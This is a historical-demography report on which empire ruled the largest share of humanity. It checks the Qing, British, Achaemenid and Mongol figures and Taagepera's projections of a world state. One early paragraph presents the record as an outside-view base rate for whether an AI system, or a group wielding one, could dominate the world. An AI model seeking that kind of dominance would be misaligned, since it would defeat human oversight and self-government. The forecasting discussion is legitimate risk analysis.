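# The largest share of world population ever ruled by a single empire

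## How the share is calculated, and the Qing and British figures

The Qing, China's last imperial dynasty, probably governed a larger share of the world's population than any other state on record, between 33 and 37% in the early nineteenth century. The British Empire covered more than twice as much land and had more subjects at its height, but its share was smaller because world population had grown by then. *What Were the Biggest Empires in History?* (Barksdale, 2026) ranks the Qing first. Other lists put Achaemenid Persia ahead of it, at 44%.

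| Empire | Quoted peak | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persia | 44% | about 480 BCE | a claim, examined next |
| Qing China | 33–37% | 1800–1820 | checked below |
| Mongol Empire | 26–31% | thirteenth century | a claim, examined next |
| British Empire | 20–26% | 1900–1947 | checked below |

A polity's peak share is the largest percentage of the world's population that lived inside its borders in any one year. A polity is any self-governing political unit, from a chiefdom to an empire, that is not subject to another. Researchers at Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological data on past societies, use nearly the same definition. Their paper *Rise of the war machines* extends it to autonomous villages and applies it "regardless of degree of centralization".

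The figure is also used outside history. People who ask whether an AI system, or a group equipped with one, could come to dominate the world sometimes start with how close anyone has come before. This is called taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how often similar things have happened rather than from the details of the case. The past cases that a forecaster counts as similar are the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within that class is its base rate. If the class is every state in history and the outcome is rule over more than half of humanity, the base rate is zero, whether the record is 37% or 44%. With a threshold of 40%, the base rate is above zero only if the Persian figure is correct.

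### From a border to a percentage

To calculate the share, a researcher draws the empire's border for a given year, adds up the people inside it, and divides by an estimate of world population for the same year. Each step has its own sources, but they overlap more than is apparent from the final percentages.

Cliopatria (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete open collection of historical borders, covering some 1,600 political entities between 3400 BCE and 2024. One member of the team had redrawn the borders in printed atlases and regional histories by hand onto a common base map, producing 508 images, each for a single year. Software then turned the coloured patches into polygons, and the team corrected names and shapes by eye. The earliest images are a few hundred years apart, so a border in ancient Egypt that seems unchanged for centuries may only reflect thin records.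 The team compared the areas with Seshat's separate estimates, and a nearly one-to-one line explained almost 90% of the variation. This is reassuring about the size of territories, but it doesn't test whether they are in the right place. Three databases disagree widely about how far the Avars, a steppe people who ruled in Hungary and Romania around 600 CE, reached into Ukraine and Poland. Bennett and colleagues warn that their borders are uncertain and that nobody has quantified the uncertainty.

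An empire's population is easy to establish only where the state counted it. Han officials registered 59.6 million people in 2 CE, and British India held a census every ten years from 1881. Most places have no comparable count from before 1900, so writers rely on a few compilations. The oldest still in general use is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For the period after 1820, economists mostly use the country and world totals of the economic historian Angus Maddison.

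The atlas has a mixed reputation. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* describes its estimates for Europe between 1 and 1200 CE as a serious attempt to cover the whole continent, but they come two centuries apart and so miss shorter swings such as the losses from the Antonine plague of 165 CE. Historians of the ancient world are harsher. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) calls the atlas "mostly built on sand" and complains that social scientists rely on it without the training to judge it. Sean Manning, in a comment at Book and Sword's *The Population of the Achaemenid Empire*, doubts the atlas's estimate that in 400 BCE four times as many people lived in what is now Greece as in what is now Iraq. He adds that McEvedy and Jones assumed exponential growth, so nobody can cite their totals as evidence of it.

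These objections matter because the more modern-looking source, HYDE, also draws on the atlas. HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, maps population onto a world grid back to 10,000 BCE. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*, use United Nations totals from 1950 on. For earlier years they rely largely on McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, with extra sources for particular countries. They build a time series for each present-day province and keep its boundary fixed throughout. Where an old estimate covers a larger area, such as the Roman Empire, they take a fraction of it.

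Klein Goldewijk and colleagues next spread each province's people over cells of about 85 square kilometres. For the present they use a satellite-aided map of where people live, and for earlier dates they gradually replace it with rules that favour good soil, gentle slopes and nearby water. The population of a HYDE cell in the year 1 is therefore a modelled number, assigned to a place where people could plausibly have lived. This allocation hardly matters for a large empire, since errors inside the border cancel out, but the provincial and world totals do matter. The world estimate is 232 million for 1 CE, with a range of 58 to 406 million, and 943 million for 1800, with a narrower range of 802 to 1,086 million.

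### The Qing

Maddison's totals for 1820, 381 million people in China and 1,041 million in the world, give a Qing share of 36.6%. Another estimate uses 330 million people around 1800 and a world population of 985 million, which gives 33.5%. Barksdale also starts from 330 million around 1800 but arrives at 37%, which would require a world population of about 890 million.

So the same Chinese headcount gives 33.5% or 37% depending on the world total used. The published totals for 1800 surveyed by Klein Goldewijk and colleagues run from 890 to 1,000 million. Dividing 330 million by the lowest and highest gives 37.1% and 33.0%, the full range in the table above. Their central estimate of 943 million gives 35.0%. Their wider range would allow 30 to 41%, though the upper end requires a world population about a tenth smaller than the lowest published estimate.

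The Chinese numerator is good for its time but falls short of a modern census. It comes from household registers that local officials compiled and sent to the court. The historian Ping-ti Ho, whose 1959 study is still the usual starting point, trusted the totals from 1776 to 1850 more than earlier or later ones. Before 1741 officials reported taxpaying units rather than people, and after 1850 the Taiping rebellion cut the court off from some of its most populous provinces. G. William Skinner later examined the returns for Sichuan and found that clerks had invented much of the growth they reported. He therefore cut the national total for 1850 from about 430 million to about 380 million.

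A correction of that size also lowers the world total, so the Qing share falls less than it otherwise would. Assuming steady percentage growth between HYDE's figures for 1800 and 1900, the world population in 1850 was roughly 1,245 million. A Qing population of 430 million is 34.5% of that. Removing 50 million invented subjects from both figures leaves 380 million out of 1,195 million, or 31.8%. The padding presumably built up over decades, so it should affect the 1820 figure less. Even the corrected share for 1850 is higher than any British share calculated below.

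The share also depends on whether the empire's tributaries are counted. Korea, Vietnam and several other neighbours sent tribute missions to Beijing and acknowledged the emperor's superior rank, but they raised their own taxes, commanded their own armies and chose their own kings, whom the emperor then confirmed. The political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of historical empires, counted only land where the empire had some undisputed military and taxation prerogatives, which excludes tributaries like Korea. Random Lives' *What was the biggest state?* (2026), a reconstruction that ranks states by population, puts the peak population of Korea under the Joseon dynasty at 15 million and that of Vietnam before French rule at 9.5 million. Adding both peaks to the Qing total for 1820 raises the share from 36.6% to at most 39%. Tibet is harder to classify because the Qing kept officials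 and a garrison in Lhasa, but it had at most 2.5 million inhabitants, so including or excluding it changes the share by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### The British Empire

With Britain the difficulty is the reverse. Officials counted most of the subjects fairly well, and the argument is about who was a subject.

The best headcount of the British Empire for 1900 is the imperial census of 1901. Its compilers arrived at about 398 million people, partly by guessing the population of the African interior. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues estimate the world's population in 1900 at 1,643 million, give or take 5%, which makes the empire's share 24%.

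A much-copied online table of empires lists 458 million British subjects in 1938, out of a world population of 2,295 million, and gives the share as 23.1%. Those figures actually give 20.0%, but the headcount looks too low. India, including the princely states, had something like 375 million people in 1938 (the 1941 census found 389 million). The United Kingdom had 47 million, and the self-governing Dominions (Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa) had about 30 million between them. That leaves only 6 million for Burma, Ceylon, Malaya and all of British Africa, when Nigeria alone had around 20 million. A share of 23.1% would mean 530 million subjects, which leaves a plausible 78 million for the colonies. The percentage and the headcount most likely came from different sources.

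The figure of 458 million fits the early 1920s better. India's 1921 census counted 319 million people, which leaves an ample 139 million for the rest of the empire. Judging by the totals for earlier and later years, the world had roughly 1,900 million people in 1920, so the empire's share comes to 24%. The empire was then at its greatest extent, having just taken over German and Ottoman territories, but it governed about the same share of the world's population as in 1900 because few people lived in those territories.

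The share depends more on which territories are counted than on which year is chosen. The table starts from 530 million people in the British Empire in 1938 and varies which territories are included.

| British Empire in 1938 | Population | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| All territories, Dominions and princely states | 530 million | 23.1% |
| Without the Dominions | 500 million | 21.8% |
| Without the Indian princely states | 440 million | 19.2% |
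| Without either | 410 million | 17.9% |
| All territories plus Egypt | 546 million | 23.8% |

The princely states were several hundred territories, with about 90 million inhabitants, where Indian rulers collected taxes and ran the courts under British supremacy. Britain controlled their defence and foreign relations and could depose a ruler, so they should be counted as part of the empire. The case for counting the Dominions separately is much stronger, at least after the Statute of Westminster of 1931 ended the British parliament's power to legislate for them without their consent. Egypt was never formally a colony. British troops occupied it from 1882, and it was a declared protectorate only from 1914 to 1922, but with 10 to 16 million people it adds well under one percentage point in any year. A strict count for 1938 therefore comes to about 22% of world population, and a generous one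 to about 24%.

### The 2026 reconstruction

In April 2026 Random Lives combined the two modern datasets by laying the Cliopatria borders over the HYDE population grid and adding up the people inside each polity for each year. This gives a Qing peak of 430 million and a British total of 640 million. India today has the largest population of any state in history, followed by the People's Republic of China. The Empire of Japan is third at 520 million, including everyone under its wartime occupation, or about 22% of the world in 1942.

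The rankings are by headcount, and the tables give no peak years or world totals, so converting them into shares takes some inference. The Qing figure of 430 million could date from about 1850, when the registers recorded 432 million, or from 1911, the dynasty's last year in the dataset. The share would be 34.5% in 1850 but only 24% in 1911, when the world population was nearly 1,770 million. The match with the registers favours 1850. The share need not have peaked in either year, because a growing empire's share still falls if the world's population grows faster. On the figures above, the Qing share was larger in 1820 than in 1850.

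The British peak of 640 million almost certainly came in the 1940s, because India supplied 450 million of it, India's population was still rising, and British rule there ended in 1947. Interpolating between the 1938 total and HYDE's 2,531 million for 1950 gives a world population of about 2,470 million in 1947, which makes the British share 26%, the top of the quoted range. The 640 million may leave out the Dominions, since Random Lives lists Canada and South Africa as separate states from 1932 and Australia from 1943. It also gives a peak of 670 million for everyone under the House of Hanover and its successors, and the Dominions would account for roughly the extra 30 million. Including them would raise the share to 27%. Hyderabad, the most populous princely state, is also listed separately from British India, although Bennett and colleagues provide a composite "British Empire" that combines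 its member territories.

A few of these totals can be checked against actual counts. The reconstruction gives the Han dynasty a peak of 51 million, but the register of 2 CE recorded 59.6 million. It gives the Soviet Union 360 million, but the last Soviet census, in 1989, found about 287 million. The 450 million for British India is also high, since the 1941 census found 389 million, including Hyderabad, and six years of growth at the rate then would add only about 30 million. If the Indian figure is too large by that margin, the British share in 1947 would fall back to about 25%. Errors of 15 to 25% are tolerable in a ranking of three hundred states, but they are as large as the gap between some of the leading candidates.

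The reconstruction is also not independent of the older estimates, since HYDE takes most of its early totals from the same few books. Its agreement with the Qing registers in 1850 probably reflects a shared source and should not count as independent confirmation. The grid also keeps changing. The reconstruction uses version 3.4, released in May 2025 (Klein Goldewijk, 2025, *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2024)*), which version 3.5 replaced a month later (Klein Goldewijk, 2025, *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*).

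Dividing by world population matters most for the states at the top of the ranking. Random Lives gives India 1,500 million people and China 1,400 million, each more than three times as many as the Qing ever ruled. Gronenborn, Hausmann and colleagues (2026), in *Diagram*, put world population in 2025 at 8.27 billion, so India's share is about 18% and China's about 17%.

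## The Persian figure of 44 per cent and the Mongol estimates

The claim that ancient Persia holds the record usually rests on Guinness World Records' *Largest empire by percentage of world population*. The entry names the Achaemenid Empire, which Cyrus the Great founded in the sixth century BCE and which stretched from Thrace and Egypt to Central Asia at its height. It states that the empire held 49.4 million of the world's 112.4 million people, or 44%, in about 480 BCE. It gives both populations to the nearest hundred thousand, although no census of any significant part of the empire survives.

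### Where the 44% came from

On his blog, Book and Sword, the historian Sean Manning traced the numbers back through old versions of Wikipedia. In September 2011, Wikipedia's list of largest empires already gave the Persian population in 480 BCE as 49.4 million, without a source. It gave the share as 20%, citing a book by the historian Barry Strauss. Strauss estimates that King Xerxes ruled 20 million of the world's 100 million people, but cites no source for either number. The list had combined his percentage with a population about two and a half times his estimate.

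By September 2013 Wikipedia's editors had changed the world population to 112.4 million and credited it to an *Encyclopaedia Iranica* article on Darius the Great that contains no estimate of world population. They had also rounded the empire's population up to 50 million, a guess that Manning often finds in books. A blog post from October 2012, TYWKIWDBI's *The Achaemenid Empire 4th century BC* (2012), narrows the date of the change, because it quotes Wikipedia's article on the empire as already giving 50 million people and 44%. Manning found the Guinness entry in September 2014 and concluded that Guinness had copied Wikipedia.

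The 112.4 million probably came from a U.S. Census Bureau table of published estimates of past world population. The table has only one estimate for 500 BCE, 100 million, from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and only one for 400 BCE, 162 million, from the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben. Since 480 BCE is a fifth of the way from the first date to the second, adding a fifth of the difference to 100 million gives exactly 112.4 million.

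Those two points come from demographers who disagree, so the growth along a line between them is mostly an artefact. Collins (2011) made this point in *World population 500BC* to bloggers who had seen the Bureau's low series rise sharply after 500 BCE and wondered whether something like an early industrial revolution had happened. McEvedy and Jones's own figures are 100 million in 500 BCE and 150 million in 200 BCE. Steady percentage growth between them gives about 103 million for 480 BCE and 115 million for 400 BCE.

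Other outlets still repeat the 44% figure. Live Science's *What was the largest empire in the world?* cites Guinness for it and for the world population of 112.4 million. Kids Discover's *The Achaemenid Empire* puts 50 million of about 110 million people, "almost half", under Persian rule. When Vivid Maps' *Largest empires by the percentage of the global population* left Persia out of its top twenty, commenters accused the site of racism. One cited Guinness, and another insisted on 50%.

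The same top twenty lists the Macedonian Empire at 15% in 320 BCE. Alexander the Great had by then conquered the whole Persian Empire and joined it to Greece. Persia's 44% and Macedonia's 15% can't both be right unless the population of the Near East collapsed in between.

### How many people the Persian kings ruled

The Greek writer Herodotus lists twenty tax districts of the Persian Empire and what each paid the king, mostly in silver. To estimate population from these payments, historians have to assume a payment per head, but a rich district may have paid more than a crowded one. Archaeologists can count the remains of villages, measure the area of towns and multiply by an assumed density, but Manning notes that nobody has tried this in many parts of the empire. Later evidence includes an inscription in which the Roman general Pompey claimed to have conquered 12,183,000 people in Anatolia,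 the Caucasus, Syria and Palestine. McEvedy and Jones call this the only firm information on Anatolia's population before Islam, but it dates from more than 250 years after the Persian Empire fell, and they suspect that victorious generals rounded up their figures.

McEvedy and Jones give the lowest of the usual estimates for the Persian Empire, 17 million. They put Alexander's empire, which they describe as basically the old Persian Empire plus Greece, at 20 million, including 3 million in Greece. Of the other 17 million, 12 million lived in the Near East, 3.5 million in Egypt and about 1.5 million in Central Asia and the Indian borderlands. Parts of this are conjecture. For early Afghanistan, they assume half the population of Iran "in the absence of any actual evidence". In their introduction, they say they did "not often" pull figures out of the sky, and they claim only that such figures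 are fairly certain within an order of magnitude.

Other compilers worked in much the same way. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, compares six sets of world totals and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". Agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

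Manning slightly overstates the imbalance between Greece and Iraq that he objects to in the atlas. The atlas's text gives Greece 3 million people and Iraq 1 to 1.25 million, a ratio of at most three to one. The imbalance is still odd, since Iraq contained Babylon and some of the most productive irrigated land in the ancient world.

Manning prefers the estimates of Aperghis, a historian of the Seleukid Empire, the largest of the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander's. Aperghis's *A model of the Seleukid economy* (2004) puts 4 to 5 million people in Mesopotamia, roughly four times as many as the atlas, and 3 to 3.5 million in Egypt, about the same as the atlas. Aperghis estimated population, production, royal revenue and coinage separately, then checked whether the results were consistent. A companion chapter, *Geography and population* (2004), describes the evidence as scarce and the analysis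 as "rather sketchy", and gives its figures as best-estimate ranges.

Herodotus's tax list gives some support to the higher Mesopotamian figure. Babylonia and Assyria paid 1,000 talents of silver a year and Egypt paid 700. Each Mesopotamian would have paid four to five times as much as each Egyptian if the atlas's populations are right, but about the same if Aperghis's are. The comparison is rough, because Egypt also supplied grain and Babylonia may have been richer.

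Manning reports that Aperghis estimated the population of the whole Persian empire in 350 BCE at 30 to 35 million. Aperghis's own summary gives perhaps 25 to 30 million for Alexander's empire in 323 BCE. Alexander held Macedonia as well as the Persian lands, so 35 million looks generous even by the higher of the two estimates.

Bret Devereaux, the ancient historian who writes ACOUP, has used a figure of about 25 million, "very roughly". He told Manning that it was a compromise between the atlas's estimate and Aperghis's, so it adds no new evidence. He thought Aperghis's work far better researched but many of the numbers slightly high. Josef Wiesehöfer reviewed the subject in *A Companion to the Achaemenid Persian Empire* (2021). Manning reads the chapter as mainly arguing that documents and archaeological surveys from Iraq could narrow the estimate there, as similar work has done for Greece.

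The table divides three estimates of the empire's population (low, high and popular) by three world totals. The first two are the published totals for 500 and 400 BCE. The third is a round number for readers who think the older compilations undercounted India, Africa and the Americas. It is higher than the other two, though Biraben's estimate of world population reaches 231 million by 200 BCE.

| Population of the empire | World of 100 million | World of 162 million | World of 200 million |
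|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 17% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| 35 million | 35% | 21.6% | 17.5% |
| 50 million | 50% | 30.9% | 25% |

A share above 40% comes only from dividing the highest estimate of the empire's population by the lowest estimate of the world's, and the two estimates rest on inconsistent assumptions. McEvedy and Jones arrive at a world population of 100 million by assuming that ancient populations were sparse nearly everywhere, including Persia, which is why they give the empire only 17 million people. If they missed two-thirds of the empire's population, they may also have missed many people in India and China.

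Even if they were wrong only about Persia, the people missing from the empire's population would also have to be added to the world total. Their world total of 115 million in 400 BCE includes about 98 million people outside the empire. Raising the empire to 50 million makes the world total 148 million and the empire's share 34%. The same correction to the smaller world total of 480 BCE gives about 37%. That would put Persia level with the Qing, but nobody has shown any evidence that the empire had 50 million people.

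The Guinness figures also leave too few people outside the empire. Subtracting the empire's 49.4 million from the world's 112.4 million leaves 63 million. McEvedy and Jones put India and China at 25 to 30 million each in the fifth century BCE, and Europe at 20 million by the end of that century. These estimates add up to about 70 million without Southeast Asia, the Americas or Africa, and only small parts of India and Europe lay inside the empire.

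The Persian share is much lower than 44% when each estimate of the empire's population is compared with a similarly low or high estimate of the world's. The atlas's 17 million out of 115 million is 15%, and Aperghis's 30 to 35 million out of Biraben's 162 million is 19 to 22%. If 35 million people were 44% of the world, the world's population would have been only 80 million, a fifth below the lowest published total. The Achaemenid Empire therefore probably ruled between a seventh and a fifth of humanity, possibly somewhat more, and its share gives no good reason to think that any state has ever passed 40%.

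### The Mongol Empire

The much-copied online table of empires gives the Mongols 110 million of the world's 429 million people, or 25.6%. The 429 million looks like another interpolation, since a straight line between Biraben's figures of 416 million for 1250 and 432 million for 1300 reaches 429 million in 1290. Vivid Maps also uses 1290 but prints 31%, without a headcount. Dividing the same 110 million by McEvedy and Jones's world total of 360 million for 1300 gives 30.6%, so the two lists may differ only in the denominator. The Vivid Maps list needs some caution, however, because it dates the Roman Empire's peak to 1500. The 120 million that Random Lives gives for the Mongol Empire would be 28% of 429 million and 33% of 360 million.

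These figures are more plausible than the Persian one, because Chinese governments had been counting households for centuries. But the conquests changed the size of the population. McEvedy and Jones estimate that China lost about a third of its people, some 35 million, and that the northern provinces lost three-quarters or more within a decade. They put the loss in Iran and Iraq at a quarter or more. They attribute the slow recovery to the Mongols wrecking irrigation works and turning farmland into pasture, which feeds far fewer people. Some of the missing Chinese may have fled or dropped out of the registers rather than died, so the true toll is uncertain.

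A compiler therefore can't add up the pre-invasion populations of the conquered countries. Adding back 35 million Chinese would raise the empire's population from 110 million to 145 million and the world's from 429 million to 464 million, which would increase the empire's share from 26% to 31%. But no Mongol ruler governed all 145 million, because many of them died in the wars that created the empire.

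The world total is uncertain for the same reason. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the world's population stayed at 360 million between 1200 and 1300, with losses in Asia cancelling growth elsewhere. Biraben estimates that it grew from 400 to 432 million.

The Mongol lands may also no longer have been one state when they held this many people. Live Science dates the division into four khanates to 88 years after the empire's founding, in 1294, the year Kublai Khan died. Random Lives ends its entry for the united empire in 1293. In practice, the khanates had begun to act separately a generation earlier. After the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke fought over the succession. By 1262 the Golden Horde, which ruled the Russian steppe, was at war with the Ilkhanate, which ruled Iran and Iraq. Kublai's armies did not finish conquering southern China until the 1270s.

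The order of events matters because southern China was the most populous part of the Mongol lands. Random Lives gives the Southern Song, the dynasty that ruled it, a peak of 74 million people. Subtracting them from the 120 million leaves 46 million, or 11 to 13% of the world, for the empire that Möngke ruled. That is probably a little low, since the south may have had fewer than 74 million people left by the time Kublai's armies finished conquering it. Even so, the Mongols never governed close to a quarter of humanity while a single ruler could command all their armies.

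| What is counted | Population | Share of a world of 432 million | Share of a world of 360 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Mongol lands, about 1290 | 110–120 million | 25–28% | 31–33% |
| Yuan China and the Ilkhanate | 97 million | 22% | 27% |
| Yuan China alone | 85 million | 20% | 24% |
| The empire under Möngke, 1259 | 46 million | 11% | 13% |

The second row takes into account that the Ilkhans of Iran still acknowledged Kublai as their superior and sought his confirmation when they took the throne. But they raised their own taxes and fought their own wars. Korea's kings had much the same relationship with the Qing emperors, so a count that excludes Korea from the Qing total should also exclude Iran from the Mongol total.

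That leaves the Yuan, the dynasty that Kublai founded in China, as the largest single state among the Mongol lands. Its 85 million people in the reconstruction were 20 to 24% of the world's population. The atlas's figures imply a smaller share. If the 35 million people lost were a third of China's population before the invasions, about 70 million were left, or 19% of the atlas's world total.

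## Five thousand years of change in the largest state's share

Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) roughly estimates that the first Egyptian kingdoms, around 3000 BCE, had about 1 million of the world's 14 million people between them, or 7%. Han China had about a quarter of humanity in 2 CE, and the Qing had about 35% at their height. India, now the most populous state, has 18%. The largest share therefore rose substantially in the first three thousand years and has both risen and fallen since.

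### How Taagepera measured concentration

Borders and sovereignty have meant very different things over five millennia, and nobody has a definition of a state that fits every period. Taagepera therefore counted the coloured patches in historical atlases as polities, because historians largely agree about them. He measured the patches at successive dates and relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for population figures. Where the maps were blank, he assumed there were many small groups, some no larger than a family.

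The atlases Taagepera used are now old. In *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (Book and Sword, 2020), Sean Manning objects to a figure of 2.8 million square kilometres for a Median empire that probably never existed. The figure apparently comes from Taagepera's earlier articles. Manning also added up the areas of the modern countries that once belonged to the Achaemenid Empire and got 6.9 million square kilometres, against Taagepera's 5.5 million. An error of that size matters for a single empire but hardly affects a trend in which the number of polities falls from around a million to a few dozen.

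Taagepera used the effective number of polities rather than a plain count, which would give Monaco the same weight as China. The effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared population shares. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5% of the world's people, the squares of 0.45, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.05 add up to 0.333. The effective number is then 3.0, meaning the world is as concentrated as if three equal states had divided it. Small states have the poorest records, but this matters little because they barely change the result.

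However, very different divisions of the world's population can have the same effective number. Shares of 34, 33 and 33% give 3.0, but so do 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1%, where one state rules more than half of humanity. The effective number still limits the largest share, because no state's squared share can exceed the sum of all the squared shares. If the effective number is 5, that sum is one fifth, so the largest state has at most 45% (the square root of one fifth).

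### Land and people followed different paths

Measured by land, the effective number may have been as high as a million before the first states. It was about 600 in the time of the Achaemenids and 30 under the Mongols, and it reached its lowest point, 9, when the British Empire was at its largest in 1925. By 1995 it had risen to 24. Taagepera fitted this curve, where t is the year AD and years BCE are negative:

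N(area) = 1300 e^(−0.0019t), r² = 0.90

The effective number halves about every 365 years on this curve, which accounts for 90% of the variation. Individual values still stray from it by up to a factor of ten. For population he found a slower decline and a looser fit:

N(population) = 31 e^(−0.0008t), r² = 0.68

This curve halves about every 870 years, but nearly all of the decline happened before 100 CE. The effective number by population was about 5 in 100 CE, returned to about 5 after 1800, and had risen to 15 by 1995. Taagepera describes it as essentially stationary since 100 CE. The fitted curve is far off for this period, giving 29 for the year 100 and 6 for 1995. That would mean the world had become almost five times as concentrated, when it had actually become less concentrated.

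China explains much of the pattern. Since about 500 BCE, any single state that held China's core lands has been by far the most populous in the world. The largest state also has the most influence on the effective number, because that number is based on the squares of states' population shares. The Qing share of 36.6% in 1820 would by itself keep the effective number below 7.5. Since then, the population of the rest of the world has grown faster than China's. The territory of present-day China had 37% of the world's people in 1800 and 21% in 1995, its lowest share in at least 1,300 years according to Taagepera.

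Nemčok and Taagepera estimate in *World population boom and stall* that around 100 CE the Han, Roman and Kushan empires together governed more than half of humanity (the Kushans ruled parts of Central Asia and northern India). All three empires fractured within a few generations.

The Han may even have matched the Qing. Han officials registered 59.6 million people, which is 26% of HYDE's world total of 232 million for 1 CE. Nemčok and Taagepera use much lower world totals, with 170 million in 250 BCE followed by a fall of about a tenth and no growth until 400 CE. The registered population is 39% of the resulting 153 million. That share is too high if the low world total is based on a smaller Chinese population than Han officials counted, but the Qing claim to the record is still less secure against the Han than against Persia.

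### The largest state's own share

The effective number combines the largest state with all the others. Taagepera and the political scientist Miroslav Nemčok later tracked the most populous state separately in their book *More People, Fewer States*. Its chapter *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations* (2024) reports that this state's share grew in proportion to the square root of world population from 3000 BCE to 1800, doubling when the population quadrupled, and has fallen since. Taagepera and Nemčok call the pattern inexplicable.

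The largest state's share of world population could not have kept doubling each time world population quadrupled. World population has grown from 943 million in 1800 to 8.27 billion today, which under this rule would have raised the Qing share from 35% to 104%. The rule also fits earlier periods only loosely. On HYDE's figures, world population roughly quadrupled between 1 and 1800 CE, so the Han share should have been half the Qing share. It was about three-quarters of the Qing share, or more if the lower estimate of world population in Han times is right.

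### Projections of a single world state

If concentration keeps increasing at a constant rate, a single state would eventually cover the world. Several writers have calculated when this would happen, and their results differ by three thousand years.

| Projection | Trend extended | Single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of historical empires | Even odds by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | About 2300 |
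| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number, by area | About 3800 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number, by population | About 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number, by area | About 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number, by population | About 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Largest state's share of land | About 4400 |
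| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Largest state's share of people | About 5300 |

The dates for the largest state come from *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024), in which Taagepera and Nemčok say they think a world state is highly unlikely much before 3000. The dates for the effective number come from their *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024), which combines all four trends into a date of about 4600.

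The anthropologist Raoul Naroll got his early date partly by assuming that some state would always be at least as large as the Soviet Union. He saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to break up, but it did 24 years later. Taagepera concluded from this that "extrapolation is not prediction", and noted that nobody had yet explained the trends quantitatively.

The population dates are the least reliable. Taagepera's curve gives the year 4300 with a rate of 0.0008, but rates of 0.00075 and 0.00085, which both round to about 0.0008, give 4580 and 4040. More seriously, the last 1,900 years contribute almost nothing to the curve's downward slope. The area curve is steadier, and Taagepera used its spread to judge that even a brief world state was highly unlikely before about 2600. By the same reasoning, two equal states could briefly divide the world as early as 2200.

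In a review of the book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch raises a different objection, that since 1945 states have largely accepted a norm against taking territory by war. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since then, and Gleditsch thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions. A projection from five thousand years of conquest can't account for this norm, although the norm could also lapse.

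### The square-root law

According to Taagepera and Nemčok's square-root law, the most populous state's share of the world's people is about the square root of its share of the world's dry land. If that state has 4% of the land, it should have about 20% of the people, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

In 1997 Taagepera derived a version of this law for the effective number from two limits. Large states tend to form where people live, so he expected population to be at least as concentrated as land, and it can't be more concentrated than if everyone lived in a single state. He had no other information, so he took the geometric mean of the two limits, which gives a square root. This is a sensible first guess that doesn't provide a mechanism, so the case for the law depends on how well it fits the data.

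The rule can't hold for every state at once. It would give a state with 4% of the land 20% of the people, so six such states would have 120%. Taagepera and Nemčok apply it to the most populous state at any given time and exempt "area empires", which are the largest by area but not the most populous.

The following check, which is original to this report, divides the areas in Taagepera's 1997 study by 133 million square kilometres, the world's dry land without Antarctica, and compares the predictions with the population shares calculated so far.

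| State | Share of land | Predicted share of people | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Empire, 500 BCE | 4.1% | 20% | 15–22% |
| Han China, about 1 CE | 4.5% | 21% | 26–39% |
| All Mongol lands, 1294 | 17.7% | 42% | 25–33% |
| Qing China, 1790 | 11.1% | 33% | 33–37% |
| British Empire, 1920 | 26.7% | 52% | 24% |
| China, 1995 | 7.3% | 27% | 21% |
| India, 2025 | 2.4% | 15% | 18% |

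The law fits the Qing, Persia and India well, but it is a poor fit for the Mongols and the British, who held huge areas of steppe, desert and tundra. According to *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, another chapter of the 2024 book, the collapse of the Chinese state briefly made Britain the most populous state as well as the largest, so Britain can't be excluded as merely an area empire. The law should therefore apply, but it predicts more than twice Britain's actual share.

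The Qing match looks slightly better than it should because Taagepera's area for the empire includes Korea, Burma, Nepal and Annam (in Vietnam). These were tributaries, which his own test of military and taxation rights should exclude. His area for 1760, before he added Burma, Nepal and Annam, gives a prediction of 31.5%.

The law is at least relevant to Persia, because neither China nor India was united in 480 BCE and the Achaemenid Empire was probably the most populous state. Under the law, a 44% share of world population would require 19% of the world's land, or nearly 26 million square kilometres, which is more than the Mongols ever held. Even with Manning's larger area, the law predicts a share of only 23%.

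This counts against the 44% figure, but not heavily. The law has missed by a factor of two, and although its largest misses are overestimates, it would also have underestimated the Han by almost half if the low world total is right. The law also rests partly on the atlas that gives Persia only 17 million people, because Taagepera took many populations from it. Another regularity is more favourable to a populous Persia. Taagepera and Nemčok find that the most populous states had between 5 and 10 people per square kilometre until 500 CE. On 5.5 million square kilometres that means 28 to 55 million people, which includes the popular estimate of 50 million but not the atlas's 17 million.

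### Why empires stop growing

No polity exceeded 1.1 million square kilometres before about 650 BCE, but after that the largest one never fell below 2.3 million. In *More People and Yet Fewer States*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) attribute such jumps in size to faster messages. They call the states before 600 BCE Runner Empires, those from then until 1800 Rider Empires, and the later ones, which had steamships and the telegraph, Engineer Empires.

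Marchetti and Ausubel (2013) propose a more exact limit in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*. They fitted S-shaped growth curves to twenty empires, mostly using Taagepera's figures for area, and concluded that expansion stops about 14 days' travel from the capital. Persian couriers changed horses every fourteen miles and covered the 1,600 miles from Sardis to Susa in a week. Inca runners were about as fast as Roman horses, and the two empires were similar in length.

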